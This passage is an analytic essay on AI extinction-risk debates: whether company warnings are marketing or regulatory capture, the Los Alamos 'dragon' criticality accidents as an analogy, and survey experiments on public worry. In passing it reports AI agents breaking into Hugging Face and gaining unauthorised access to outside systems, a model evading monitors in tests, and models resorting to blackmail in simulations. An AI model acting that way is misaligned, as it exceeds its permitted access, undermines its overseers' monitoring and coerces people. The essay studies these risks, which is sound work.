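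Newport and Jerry Kaplan argue mainly about machines that escape human control, which is only one kind of long-term risk. Another is that bad actors could use AI to develop biological weapons, which requires neither superintelligence nor a machine with goals. Anthropic told prospective investors about this risk, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, and Kaplan himself lists biological warfare among the real threats to humanity's existence.

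To refute premise 5, a sceptic has to show that the risk is extremely small, which is harder than showing that the companies' staff overestimate it. *The Doomsday Moat*, a post on the blog Notes from the Circus, puts the chance that larger language models will produce artificial general intelligence within five years at between 1% and 15%. If such a system had a 10% chance of causing extinction, which is the low end of Hinton's range for superintelligence, the total risk would be between 0.1% and 1.5%.

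A one-third rule would require Anthropic to spend $2 billion over half a year. Even if the risk is only 0.1%, as the sceptic estimates, the money would be worth spending if it removed about 1/1,700 of that risk. This calculation uses the same US value of a life as before and counts only Americans. At the sceptic's estimate, there is therefore still a good case for a company-sized research budget, though not for spending several percent of national income.

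In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object that calculations like this one use falsely precise numbers. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that studies automated decisions, they argue that a coin's chance of landing heads comes from repeated trials, whereas a probability of extinction comes from asking experts about something that has never happened. They cite an earlier essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction by AI has no reference class, meaning no set of similar past events from which to calculate a rate.

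The lack of a reference class is a good reason not to treat 10% as a measurement, but it applies equally to low estimates. Jerry Kaplan's comparison with aliens has no reference class either. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can prove the critics' claim that companies do far too little or the sceptics' claim that the risk is too small to matter.

### Fear as a sales pitch

In the second half of its argument, *The Doomsday Moat* (Notes from the Circus) argues that investors have paid for machines that can do almost any intellectual work, that language models are useful but won't become such machines, and that competitors and cheaper local computing will take much of the value they do create. In this account, talk of extinction helps to make up for the shortfall, because a technology that could end the world must be extraordinarily powerful. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.”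 That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the same connection between warnings about AI and its apparent power.

The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, published in April 2026, compares Anthropic's warnings about its Mythos model to OpenAI's handling of its language model GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 from general release as too dangerous, then released it without any disaster. According to the article, the episode drew more attention to OpenAI's work. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares when it gave its warnings, said Mythos was so good at finding security flaws that only a few selected companies could use it.

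The two cases turned out differently. GPT-2 was either a false alarm or an unnecessary precaution. Anthropic may have hoped for publicity when it warned about hacking, but it may also have been right. In the summer after that warning, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. These incidents don't confirm everything Anthropic said about Mythos, but they show that AI could do roughly the kind of thing the company had warned about.

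Investors do not seem to mind talk of catastrophe. *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) describes the prospect of an apocalypse as "surprisingly bullish". Anthropic's shares rose 17% above their offer price on 19 November, their first day of trading. The rise is poor evidence that fear of AI attracted buyers, because a company with revenue of more than $65 billion a year might have attracted them anyway.

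Investors also have a simpler reason to ignore extinction, which is that it would make shares, bonds and cash all worthless. If an investor believes there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, that danger is no reason to hold bonds instead of Anthropic's shares. But if an AI accident killed a thousand people, the company's shares would collapse while bonds kept most of their value. A company can therefore warn of human extinction with little effect on its share price, while discussing smaller accidents may lower the price more. Loi and colleagues make the related point that a catastrophe would make profits irrelevant.

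Anthropic's prospectus is a partial test of the marketing theory, because if fear sells shares, the company had a strong reason to make extinction prominent in it. Its risk section has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. But the filing of Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, has 50,400, so much of the length probably reflects current legal habits. Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and thezvi reads the document as an attempt to claim a grand mission while sounding like a normal company.

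Anthropic did advertise its own care. Mint quotes the founders' letter, which says they started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits "and avoid its dangers". Danger still helps this pitch, because customers would have little reason to pay extra for a careful company if the industry were harmless. But the pitch also gives Anthropic a reason to stop short of frightening its customers.

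In a 2024 essay, which *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) analyses, Amodei explained that he stresses risks to "maximize leverage" and because companies praising AI's benefits can sound like propagandists. A marketing adviser might give the same reasons, since studies going back to the 1940s found that speakers can be more persuasive when they admit weaknesses in their case, as The Straits Times notes. But a sincere person who wanted to be believed would also avoid sounding like a propagandist, so we can infer little about his motives from the essay.

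Even if every company warning were an advertisement, readers should ignore the warnings, not conclude that the risk is low. Suppose someone puts the chance of disaster at 5% and thinks companies would issue warnings 90% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it weren't. After hearing a warning, they should raise their estimate to about 5.6% (0.045/(0.045 + 0.76)). If companies would warn equally often in both cases, the estimate should stay at 5%. It should fall only if companies were more likely to warn when there was no danger.

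The marketing theory is also weaker when applied to people who have nothing to sell. Notes from the Circus grants that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two early writers on the subject, developed the argument about long-term risks before today's AI companies existed, and that Hinton left Google to speak freely. On this account, the companies made use of an argument that others had made sincerely. That is plausible, but it doesn't refute the argument.

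### Rules that only large companies can afford

Economists have long suspected that industries welcome some of the rules they complain about. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes George Stigler, who formalised the theory of regulatory capture and held that an industry's regulation is, as a rule, "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The article also cites Thomas Metcalf, who argued in 2025 that AI is especially open to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few companies control most of the resources.

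The argument usually rests on fixed costs. Suppose testing, audits and paperwork cost every developer $65 million a year. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $65 billion, but 65% for a start-up with revenue of $100 million. A large company could therefore gain from a rule it also has to obey. Warnings about extinction would help it by making strict rules seem necessary.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), the best recent survey of how AI companies influence regulation, supports the suspicion of capture but gives little support to this particular theory. It lists 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and political donations to the hiring of former officials. The researchers counted 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles, 75 of them Reuters reports from around three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025.

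They also recorded the arguments that people used to justify the influence. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16% of the articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15%. People also appealed to national interest and competitiveness. None of the 11 recurring arguments was that AI might cause extinction, even though one of the periods covered the first summit in Britain, when such warnings were common. In this sample, companies and their allies mostly argued for fewer rules.

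The counts are rough. Before discussing their disagreements, the two people who read each article had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, and had none in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues also took a quarter of the articles from a collection that experts had compiled on regulation and capture, and they do not claim to measure whether any mechanism changed a law. Warnings of extinction could be counted under two of their categories, "hyping technologies" and "ethics washing", which means posing as a guardian of ethics or safety without meaningful action. But the categories also include "undermining risks/harms", which is the opposite of exaggeration. The sample also ends before the companies called in 2026 for limits on the pace of development.

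Regulatory capture can happen without compliance costs. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government 5% of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Notes from the Circus argues that the government would then lose money whenever it restricted OpenAI or a competitor overtook the company. This conflict of interest would be serious, but it has little to do with talk of extinction. OpenAI presented the offer as a way to share the wealth AI creates, and Anthropic has held no such discussions.

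In *AI will not "launch" again*, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson (2026) considers war, inequality and climate change more urgent than any sudden leap in AI. She suspects that the AI industry has captured part of the British state, and complains that Britain pays £100 million a year for industry lobbyists in its AI Security Institute. Her short post offers no evidence for the charge. The institute has reported that OpenAI's Astra was more likely than its predecessor to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, which is hard to explain as lobbying for OpenAI.

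Supporters of regulation can grant that large companies may benefit from the rules and still want them. Drug approval favours companies that can afford trials, but also keeps dangerous drugs off the market. Judging by the race models, a common limit could reduce danger even if the leading company proposed it for selfish reasons. A useful way to judge a proposal is to ask whether it exempts small developers whose models pose little danger, who checks compliance, and whether it would ever stop the company proposing it from doing something profitable.

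### Attention taken from present harm

AlgorithmWatch objects to the priority given to long-term risks, though Loi and colleagues accept that the risks are real. They criticize treating superintelligence as inevitable, because this shifts the debate from whether citizens want it to how to align it. They also object to a calculation common in longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. If preventing extinction would save trillions of future lives, even a very small chance of success outweighs any benefit to people alive now, including protection from algorithmic discrimination or privacy violations.

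The objection works against anyone who relies on that arithmetic, but premise 5 does not need it. The case for a company-sized safety budget is based only on people alive today. Loi and colleagues also describe a slower route to catastrophe, in which rights violations erode democracy until societies can no longer cooperate against grave threats. That would also be a long-term risk, and a reason to take some present harms more seriously.

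Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, accuses the companies of deliberately using the confusion. Tobacco executives met at a New York hotel in 1953 and decided to respond to evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives have found a new method, drawing attention to much larger future dangers. He writes that until a few years ago, official American and European documents on AI risk dealt with proven problems and did not mention the collapse of society.

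Kayser-Bril's main example is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In September 2023 she repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed that May. Moments later she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed, and within months she was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act. He thinks it more likely that executives noticed the argument worked than that they plotted together.

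The order of events fits his theory, but it does not show that the warning caused the weaker rules. Birhane and colleagues point to a more ordinary influence, industry's demand to "simplify" the law, which they say the Commission adopted. In their sample, the cases in which governments adopted industry's views appeared most often alongside arguments about competitiveness. An official who repeats a warning about extinction and then loosens regulation may have taken the warning from one group of lobbyists and the case for looser regulation from another.

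Kayser-Bril's theory that companies talk about catastrophe to escape regulation also conflicts with the simplest version of the capture theory, in which they do it to obtain regulation. Both could be true if companies want rules for hypothetical future systems but not for the products they sell now. Critics would have a stronger case if they tested this by comparing the laws each company supports.

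The case also depends on the premise that attention to one kind of risk must reduce attention to the other. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes fears of extinction as "wishful worries" that overshadow current problems, and *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that such accounts of risk constrain what governments decide. Both papers interpret how people talk, and experiments are needed to test whether the public has a fixed amount of concern to divide between risks.

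Companies that do more about current harms also seem to do more about long-term risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the three highest grades for current harms in the Future of Life Institute's index and were also the only companies to score above an F on existential safety. This may be because richer companies do more of everything, or because the same reviewers gave both grades. Still, one would not expect this pattern if companies neglected present harms to work on long-term risks.

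Displacement could still matter for premise 5 if long-term research takes people away from work that prevents other harms. If a hundred engineers leave a fraud-detection team to do long-term research, the resulting losses to fraud victims lower the amount a company should spend on long-term risks. There is no such loss if those engineers would otherwise have made the next model more powerful.

### How a company can say much and do little

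A company can exaggerate a risk, claiming more than the evidence supports, while still giving that risk too little weight in its decisions. Suppose the evidence supports a 2% chance of disaster. If the chief executive says the chance is 20%, but the company's budget would make sense only if it were 0.1%, the company has exaggerated the risk tenfold in public and underweighted it twentyfold in its spending.

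Competition can lead companies to warn more about long-term risks while cutting back on safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every precaution lowers a team's score, but a public warning would not. If warnings also attract recruits, customers or sympathetic officials, a company gains by issuing more of them.

Elon Musk's record is the clearest example. In March 2023 he signed a public call for a moratorium on new language models. The call warned of losing "control of our civilization". Kayser-Bril notes that none of the executives who signed it followed their own advice. Outside reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at Musk's own company, xAI.

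OpenAI's history is more mixed. Altman said in 2023 that "we face existential risk", and that year the company promised its superalignment team computing power, but Fortune's sources said it never came close to providing it. Birhane and colleagues report that Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped form a political fund, with tens of millions of dollars in pledges, to promote "industry-friendly policies". But OpenAI also went beyond talk when it gave up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra at an awkward time.

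Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. The prospectus also describes a business plan that depends on AI helping to build better AI, and thezvi summarises it as claiming that Anthropic will otherwise lose to its rivals. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that "capability could outpace safety". Thezvi also concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. Within weeks it did slow down on its own, by postponing its next flagship model, so a company's statements can understate as well as overstate what it will do.

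A critic who thinks AI poses no lasting danger can accuse companies of exaggerating that danger, but not of neglecting it. Newport avoids this contradiction by accusing companies of exaggerating the risk of extinction while neglecting the risk of more attacks like the one on Hugging Face, which he expects to happen. He compares OpenAI's test to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will finish without crashing.

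He also writes that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly believe humanity's fate depends on who wins the race to build the most powerful technology ever. He argues that people who believe this tend to care less about the damage they do along the way. If he is right, sincere warnings can add to the pressure to race. He proposes outside intervention, which many of the people he calls believers also want.

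## "Tickling the dragon's tail" and other comparisons with dangerous experiments

Newport's example of self-driving cars on a motorway is one of many comparisons between developing AI and running a dangerous experiment. Another is "tickling the dragon's tail", a phrase from Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Applied to AI, it suggests that developers are provoking something they may not be able to control. Brief searches of the web and the news found no named person who has used the phrase about AI, so it is unclear how common it is in that debate. The comparison is still worth testing because the Los Alamos physicists left detailed records of what they did, what went wrong and what they changed.

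### Criticality and the Dragon

When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases energy and, on average, about 2.5 neutrons. Some of these neutrons split more nuclei, while others escape or are absorbed by nuclei that do not split. In the talk *Experiments with the Dragon Machine*, Malenfant (2021), a retired Los Alamos criticality specialist, follows 100 neutrons through a reactor. If 40 cause another fission, they produce 100 new neutrons and the reaction continues at a steady rate, a state called criticality. If 43 do, they produce about 107 and the reaction grows. In a bomb, about 88 do, producing 220.

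The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Adding uranium raises k, and so does surrounding the uranium with a material that reflects escaping neutrons back.

A growing reaction can be slow enough to control because a little under 1% of the neutrons appear late, some of them seconds after the fission. If k is 1.005, the reaction grows by only about 5% a second. At a slightly higher k, the reaction can sustain itself without the late neutrons, which is called prompt criticality. It can then grow a millionfold in a few thousandths of a second.

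An atomic bomb needs prompt criticality, and in 1944 nobody had yet produced it. That October, the physicist Otto Frisch proposed to produce it for an instant by dropping a slug of uranium compound through a hole in a larger block of the same material. The proposal went to a council that included Enrico Fermi and Richard Feynman. *Experiments with the Dragon Machine* (Malenfant, 2005) reprints a 1969 talk in which Frisch said he had heard that Feynman chuckled and compared the idea to "tickling the tail of a sleeping dragon".

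Frisch was not at the meeting, so his account is second-hand. But he also credited Feynman with the comparison in his technical report of September 1945, less than a year after the proposal. The attribution is therefore fairly secure, though Feynman's exact words are uncertain.

The team produced the first prompt chain reaction on 18 January 1945. The slug kept the assembly prompt critical for about a hundredth of a second, and the number of neutrons grew by a factor of up to a trillion. One burst reached a peak power of 20 megawatts and warmed the uranium by 6°C.

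Frisch compared his curiosity to that of an explorer who wants to look into a volcano's crater "but not fall in", and he took precautions. The operators stood about 12 metres away behind a thick wall of concrete and earth. If they carried out certain steps in the wrong order, the equipment dropped the slug before the rest of the assembly was in place. They also made test drops with part of the uranium lowered out of position.

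The experiment was still hurried. The team built the machine in a few weeks and used it for only a few days at a time, because chemists were waiting to turn the uranium into bombs. The last burst, on 11 February, made the uranium blocks blister and swell but injured nobody.

### The deaths of Daghlian and Slotin

Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin both worked on the Dragon, but they died after later experiments they assembled by hand. On the night of 21 August 1945, with only a guard nearby, Daghlian was stacking bricks of tungsten carbide, a neutron reflector, around a 6.2-kilogram ball of plutonium. His counters showed that one more brick would make the assembly supercritical. As he pulled the brick back, it slipped and fell onto the pile. He pushed it off quickly, but he had already received a fatal dose of radiation and died the following month.

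Slotin interviewed Daghlian the next day and had photographs taken to reconstruct the accident, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Richard Malenfant's Interview*, recorded in 2005. On 21 May 1946, Slotin used the same plutonium to show a colleague, Alvin Graves, how to bring an assembly close to criticality. He placed the ball between two hollow halves of beryllium, another reflector, and had to keep the upper half from closing completely, but it closed. People in the room saw a blue flash, and Slotin threw the upper half off. He died nine days later.

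In popular accounts, Slotin was holding the halves apart with a screwdriver, which slipped. Malenfant told the museum he had never found a document confirming this. He thinks Slotin removed the last wedge supporting the upper half, and that his thumb, deep in a hole at the top, reflected enough extra neutrons to cause the burst. When the laboratory repeated the experiment by remote control in April 1947, there was no burst.

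Malenfant also objects to calling Slotin's demonstration "tickling the tail of the dragon", because the name belonged to Frisch's machine. The distinction affects what the comparison means for AI. A council had reviewed the risky Dragon experiment, and a machine carried it out behind a wall, whereas Slotin improvised his demonstration by hand with onlookers around the table.

The best record of that afternoon is a memo that Raemer Schreiber, a physicist who was in the room, wrote a week later. *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) reproduces it. Slotin had offered to do the demonstration "in about two minutes". Schreiber answered that he would leave if it took two minutes but stay if it took half an hour. He meant it as a joke, because everyone there trusted Slotin's skill and judgment.

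Schreiber did not think Slotin was criminally negligent. Slotin had followed the existing rules, at least nominally, and the people who understood the experiment had accepted it by saying nothing. Schreiber therefore doubted that new rules alone would prevent another accident. He wanted each plan sent in advance to several people, any of whom could veto it, and he wanted observers whose job was to stop anything that looked dangerous. He also advised moving people to other work once the experiments no longer made them nervous.

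The laboratory's deputy director suspended all hand assembly until there was a facility for remote assembly. The new rules required two independent safety devices, written procedures and a prediction of the critical point from measurements made safely below it. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 235U and 239Pu Metal and Hydride Systems* reports only one later fatal accident of this kind in the United States, a reactor explosion in 1961 that killed three people.

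### Where the comparison fits AI

The physicists could estimate when an assembly would become critical. If k is 0.9, each neutron from an outside source leads to 10 neutrons in total. If k is 0.99, it leads to 100, and at criticality the number has no limit. After each addition of material, the physicists could plot 1 divided by this multiplication and see roughly where the line would reach zero. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 235U and 239Pu Metal and Hydride Systems* (2021) gives some of their results. They estimated that 15.8 kilograms of uranium-235 would be critical inside a natural uranium reflector, close to the later figure of 16.1. With tungsten carbide their estimate was about 14% too low, which was the safer direction because it made them expect criticality too early.

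Those figures apply to simple spheres. The physicists could not accurately predict how complicated arrangements would behave, especially when a person's hand was acting as a reflector. Plotting the measurements was a good method, but Malenfant found no sign that Slotin was doing so during the demonstration.

AI developers have no equivalent of a neutron counter for loss of control. Pachocki's proposed limits are based on how well a model compresses text. This measure would show that a model was becoming more capable, but nobody knows at what score it would become uncontrollable. Unlike neutrons, a model may also try to deceive the people measuring it. GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors in some tests, so a reassuring reading may partly reflect a model's skill at avoiding detection.

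The danger at Los Alamos was also local. In notes from July 1945, Frisch expected that if the slug stuck in a larger successor to the Dragon, the explosion would equal a few tons of TNT, enough to destroy the building but not laboratories a mile away. Later estimates of the doses in Slotin's accident put his at more than 50 times that of the least exposed person in the room. Distance gives much less protection from software, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

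Most of the people at risk at Los Alamos were in the room and understood the experiment, but Schreiber wrote that two of the eight present, including the security guard, did not know enough to object. Almost everyone at risk from advanced AI is in the guard's position. The comparison therefore understates the problem described in premise 3, that much of the harm would fall on people who had no part in the decision.

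The survivors could learn from an accident, but did so slowly. Before Daghlian's accident, the Dragon's last burst had damaged its uranium, and in June 1945 water leaked into a box of uranium and set off an unplanned reaction. The staff did not treat either event as a criticality accident at the time. After Daghlian died, the laboratory banned working alone on hazardous experiments, which Frisch recalled the rules had already forbidden. The staff continued to assemble experiments by hand until Slotin's fatal accident.

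OpenAI was similarly slow to act on the early signs of trouble with its agents. Society can survive several accidents like the one at Hugging Face and improve its safeguards after each, but it would not have that chance after an irreversible loss of control.

Secrecy can also keep a lesson from spreading. Frisch's report on the Dragon remained classified until 1957 and did not reach the public until 1995. Weapons laboratories in the Soviet Union and Russia had fatal criticality accidents in 1968 and 1997, long after Los Alamos had moved its people out of the room. An AI company that learns from a near miss makes its rivals safer only if it tells them what happened.

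A sceptic can object that the comparison assumes the danger is real. Radiation had injured people long before 1945, and the physicists knew that a chain reaction was possible. Jerry Kaplan, however, told Mounk that extinction by AI is "a made-up risk". The comparison doesn't refute this, because it describes how to behave around a hazard and gives no evidence that the hazard exists. It is stronger when applied to smaller-scale loss of control, which has already happened.

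### Haste, habit and skill

*Criticality Experiments with Fast 235U and 239Pu Metal and Hydride Systems* defends the Los Alamos physicists partly on the grounds that they were in a race, pointing out that thousands of troops were dying every day in 1945. The war explains the speed of the Dragon experiment, but it is a weaker explanation for the deaths of Daghlian and Slotin. Daghlian's accident came about a week after Japan announced its surrender, and Slotin's came nine months later.

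Slotin offered to finish in two minutes because he found the work familiar, not because he was competing with anyone. People can become careless without any pressure, and habits formed under pressure may outlast it. An agreement among AI companies to slow down would remove a reason to hurry, but staff used to rushing tests and ignoring alerts might keep doing so.

A good safety record can also make people too confident. If a demonstration has a 1% chance of going wrong, there is about a 60% chance of doing it 50 times without an accident. Fifty successes are therefore only weak evidence that the risk is below 1%. A safety record is even weaker evidence in AI, because each new model is more capable than the earlier models the record covers.

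Slotin's skill did matter, because he acted quickly enough to end the burst. Schreiber called him the safety device and warned that remote control alone might have made things worse, since with nobody there to pull the pieces apart, the reaction might have become a real explosion. Schreiber wanted both remote control and an automatic way to stop the reaction as fast as possible. OpenAI's automatic stop failed on 20 September 2026, and employees had to end the training run by hand.

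The Los Alamos comparison therefore supports a conditional pause. The laboratory stopped the most dangerous way of working, developed a safer one and then resumed its experiments. It did not ask whether anyone should be making nuclear weapons, so the comparison does not support stopping the development of superintelligence altogether.

### Comparisons that recommend something else

Some physicists wondered whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who directed the wartime plutonium research in Chicago, said in an interview published in 1959 that he and his colleagues would not have gone ahead if the chance had been more than about three in a million. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, applies this risk limit to AI.

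The Compton comparison fits existential risk better than the Dragon comparison, because the harm Compton considered would have been global and irreversible. It also provides a clear rule, which is to set a maximum risk in advance and stop if the estimate exceeds it. Hinton's lower figure of 10% is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit, and even the sceptical estimate of 0.1% derived from *The Doomsday Moat* is more than 300 times that limit.

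A limit of a three-in-a-million chance of extinction is strict, but it still allows some risk. With 8 billion people alive, that chance amounts to 24,000 expected deaths. Bengio's rule that no risk of catastrophe is acceptable would forbid taking that chance.

It is hard to produce a risk estimate reliable enough to compare with Compton's limit. Compton's colleagues could calculate whether burning nitrogen would lose heat faster than it produced it. AI researchers have no comparable calculation for loss of control, so a company could meet the limit by choosing optimistic assumptions. Compton also gave his number long after the test, and probably no one used it as a formal rule in 1945.

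In February 2026 Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, warned that the race to sell AI could lead to an accident like the Hindenburg fire of 1937, which killed 36 people and destroyed public confidence in passenger airships. The comparison supports thorough testing before release. It also appeals to the companies' own interests, because an industry that rushes an unsafe product to market could lose everything it hoped to gain.

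This warning does not depend on superintelligence, so even people who dismiss the risk of extinction can accept it. But it concerns a disaster that society survives, and its prediction about public confidence is uncertain because airship passengers could switch to ocean liners and later to aeroplanes, while businesses that depend on AI may have no good substitute. The attack on Hugging Face did not stop investors from bidding up Anthropic's shares four months later, though an accident that killed people might have a very different effect.

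A comparison that the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström made in 2025 is mainly about consent. He imagined a taxi driver who proposes to jump an opening bridge. The driver would share the danger and might sincerely accept it, but neither that nor telling his passengers the odds would give him the right to risk their lives. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors about catastrophic risks, and they could decide whether to buy the shares, but the rest of the public had no such choice.

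A passenger in a taxi about to jump a gap would tell the driver to stop or let him out. Nobody can get out of a world with superintelligence in it, so the comparison suggests a need for laws that give the public a say before a company takes the risk. It leaves out the possible benefits of AI, such as new medicines. A passenger with an urgent reason to reach the other side might accept some danger, but the driver would still have to ask him first.

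*Superintelligence is a dragon*, by the journalist Casey Newton, published in Platformer in August 2026, takes its comparison from the television series *House of the Dragon*, in which one family rules because it controls almost all the dragons. These dragons are awake, and their owners use them as weapons. Newton was answering an essay in which Mark Zuckerberg argued that "delivering superintelligence to everyone" was the best path, because people with competing interests would keep one another in check.

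Newton replied that nobody in the series suggests making the world safer by giving every person a dragon. He objected that Zuckerberg had no plan for a harm "we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. His comparison is an argument for restricting access and improving control before a wide release. Newton disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which competes with Zuckerberg's company, Meta, but readers can judge the argument on its merits.

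Zuckerberg's worry about monopoly remains, and Newton agrees that concentrated power over AI would be terrifying. In the series, a single family with dragons keeps a brutal peace until it splits, which leads to a ruinous civil war. The comparison gives a good reason not to hand out AI freely, but it doesn't help decide who should control it.

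## Whether talk of catastrophe changes what the public worries about

People who compare AI to a dragon, or its developers to a reckless taxi driver, usually hope to change what their audience worries about. Researchers can use a framing experiment to test whether a message does this. They randomly assign participants to groups, give each group a different text and ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes large groups similar at the start, so a clear difference in their answers probably comes from the texts.

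Reading about a risk can change how worried people are, which risks they rank first or which policies they support, and it can change one of these without the others. Suppose a woman rates her worry about AI-assisted fraud at 8 out of 10 and her worry about extinction at 3. After reading about extinction, she raises her rating for extinction to 5, but fraud still worries her most. If she already supported strict rules for AI because of fraud, her view on policy stays the same too.

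*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports an experiment on climate change in which American parents received AI-written messages presented as letters from the future. The letters increased the parents' empathy for people living in 2050, but the researchers detected no change in support for climate policy or in donations.

### Headlines about extinction

In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. The editorial is a well-known statement of the distraction hypothesis, which AlgorithmWatch and other critics have also defended. If the hypothesis is true of individuals, reading about extinction should make people worry less about present harms.

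Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Their first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

Participants in three groups read five headlines, each with a short introduction. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks and the third about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

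In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked participants how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various problems. They realised that this question might mix up how probable a problem is with how bad it would be, so they added separate questions about the likelihood of each outcome within ten years and its impact if it happened.

The table compares people who read headlines about existential risks with the control group. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The adjusted values are higher because they correct for the many comparisons the researchers made, some of which would look significant by luck.

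| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
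| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about 7% of the length of the five-point scale. They did not make it seem less capable of causing immediate harm, and in the first experiment they made it seem more capable of doing so.

The main evidence for the distraction hypothesis is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Its unadjusted p-value was 0.45, which implies the true effect probably lay between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. The second experiment included British participants, and each person rated one statement of each kind instead of all of them. Either difference might explain the conflicting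 results. Reading about extinction may therefore distract some people slightly, but a large effect looks unlikely.

In every group, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though extinction would be far worse than biased hiring software. Some participants may not have had extinction clearly in mind, or a ten-point scale may have been too short for them to express the difference.

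Ratings are a weak test of whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from other risks, because people can raise all their ratings at once, whereas a ministry with a fixed budget has to choose between risks. Hoes and Gilardi also had participants rank the risks, asked some about policy and invited some to sign a petition, but their article concentrates on the ratings.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, also treats the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but leaves open whether concern about existential risk takes funding, expertise or regulators' attention away from present harms.

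The institutional version of the hypothesis requires several causal steps. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes one sequence, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, which then draws attention away from current harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation for the first step, which is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development that followed made people worry about extinction. It accepts that technology executives can distract from current harms by opposing regulation and offering to regulate themselves instead. A survey experiment cannot test any of these steps. Researchers would have to compare what governments and funders did before and after the warnings spread.

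### Longer readings

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans much more to read than five headlines. Participants received seven to eight pages about catastrophic risk. The pages came from a paper by the Center for AI Safety, a newspaper article about Hinton's departure from Google and an Anthropic report on models that resorted to blackmail in simulations.

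After reading them, participants took a more negative view of AI's effect on society, with the average falling from 2.25 to 1.85 on a five-point scale. Their confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. These drops are 10% and 8% of the scale's length, not much larger than the effect of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines, although the two studies asked different questions.

Hou and colleagues measured these changes by comparing the same people's answers before and after reading, and people may answer differently the second time for reasons unrelated to the reading. The study's main experiment offers a partial check because it randomly assigned another 718 participants to read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Their opinion of AI's effect on society rose slightly, so answering twice doesn't explain the fall in the catastrophe group.

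The same check changes the result for loss of control. Agreement with statements about this risk fell from 3.21 to 3.07 in the catastrophe group, and Hou and colleagues judged the evidence inconclusive. But participants rated different statements the second time. The first set included the mild claim that AI can influence people's opinions, while the second included the claim that people might become unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, including by about 0.35 points among those who read neutral articles about language models, compared with 0.14 in the catastrophe group. The catastrophe readings may therefore have raised concern about loss of control by about 0.2 points, though 97 people are too few to be confident of this.

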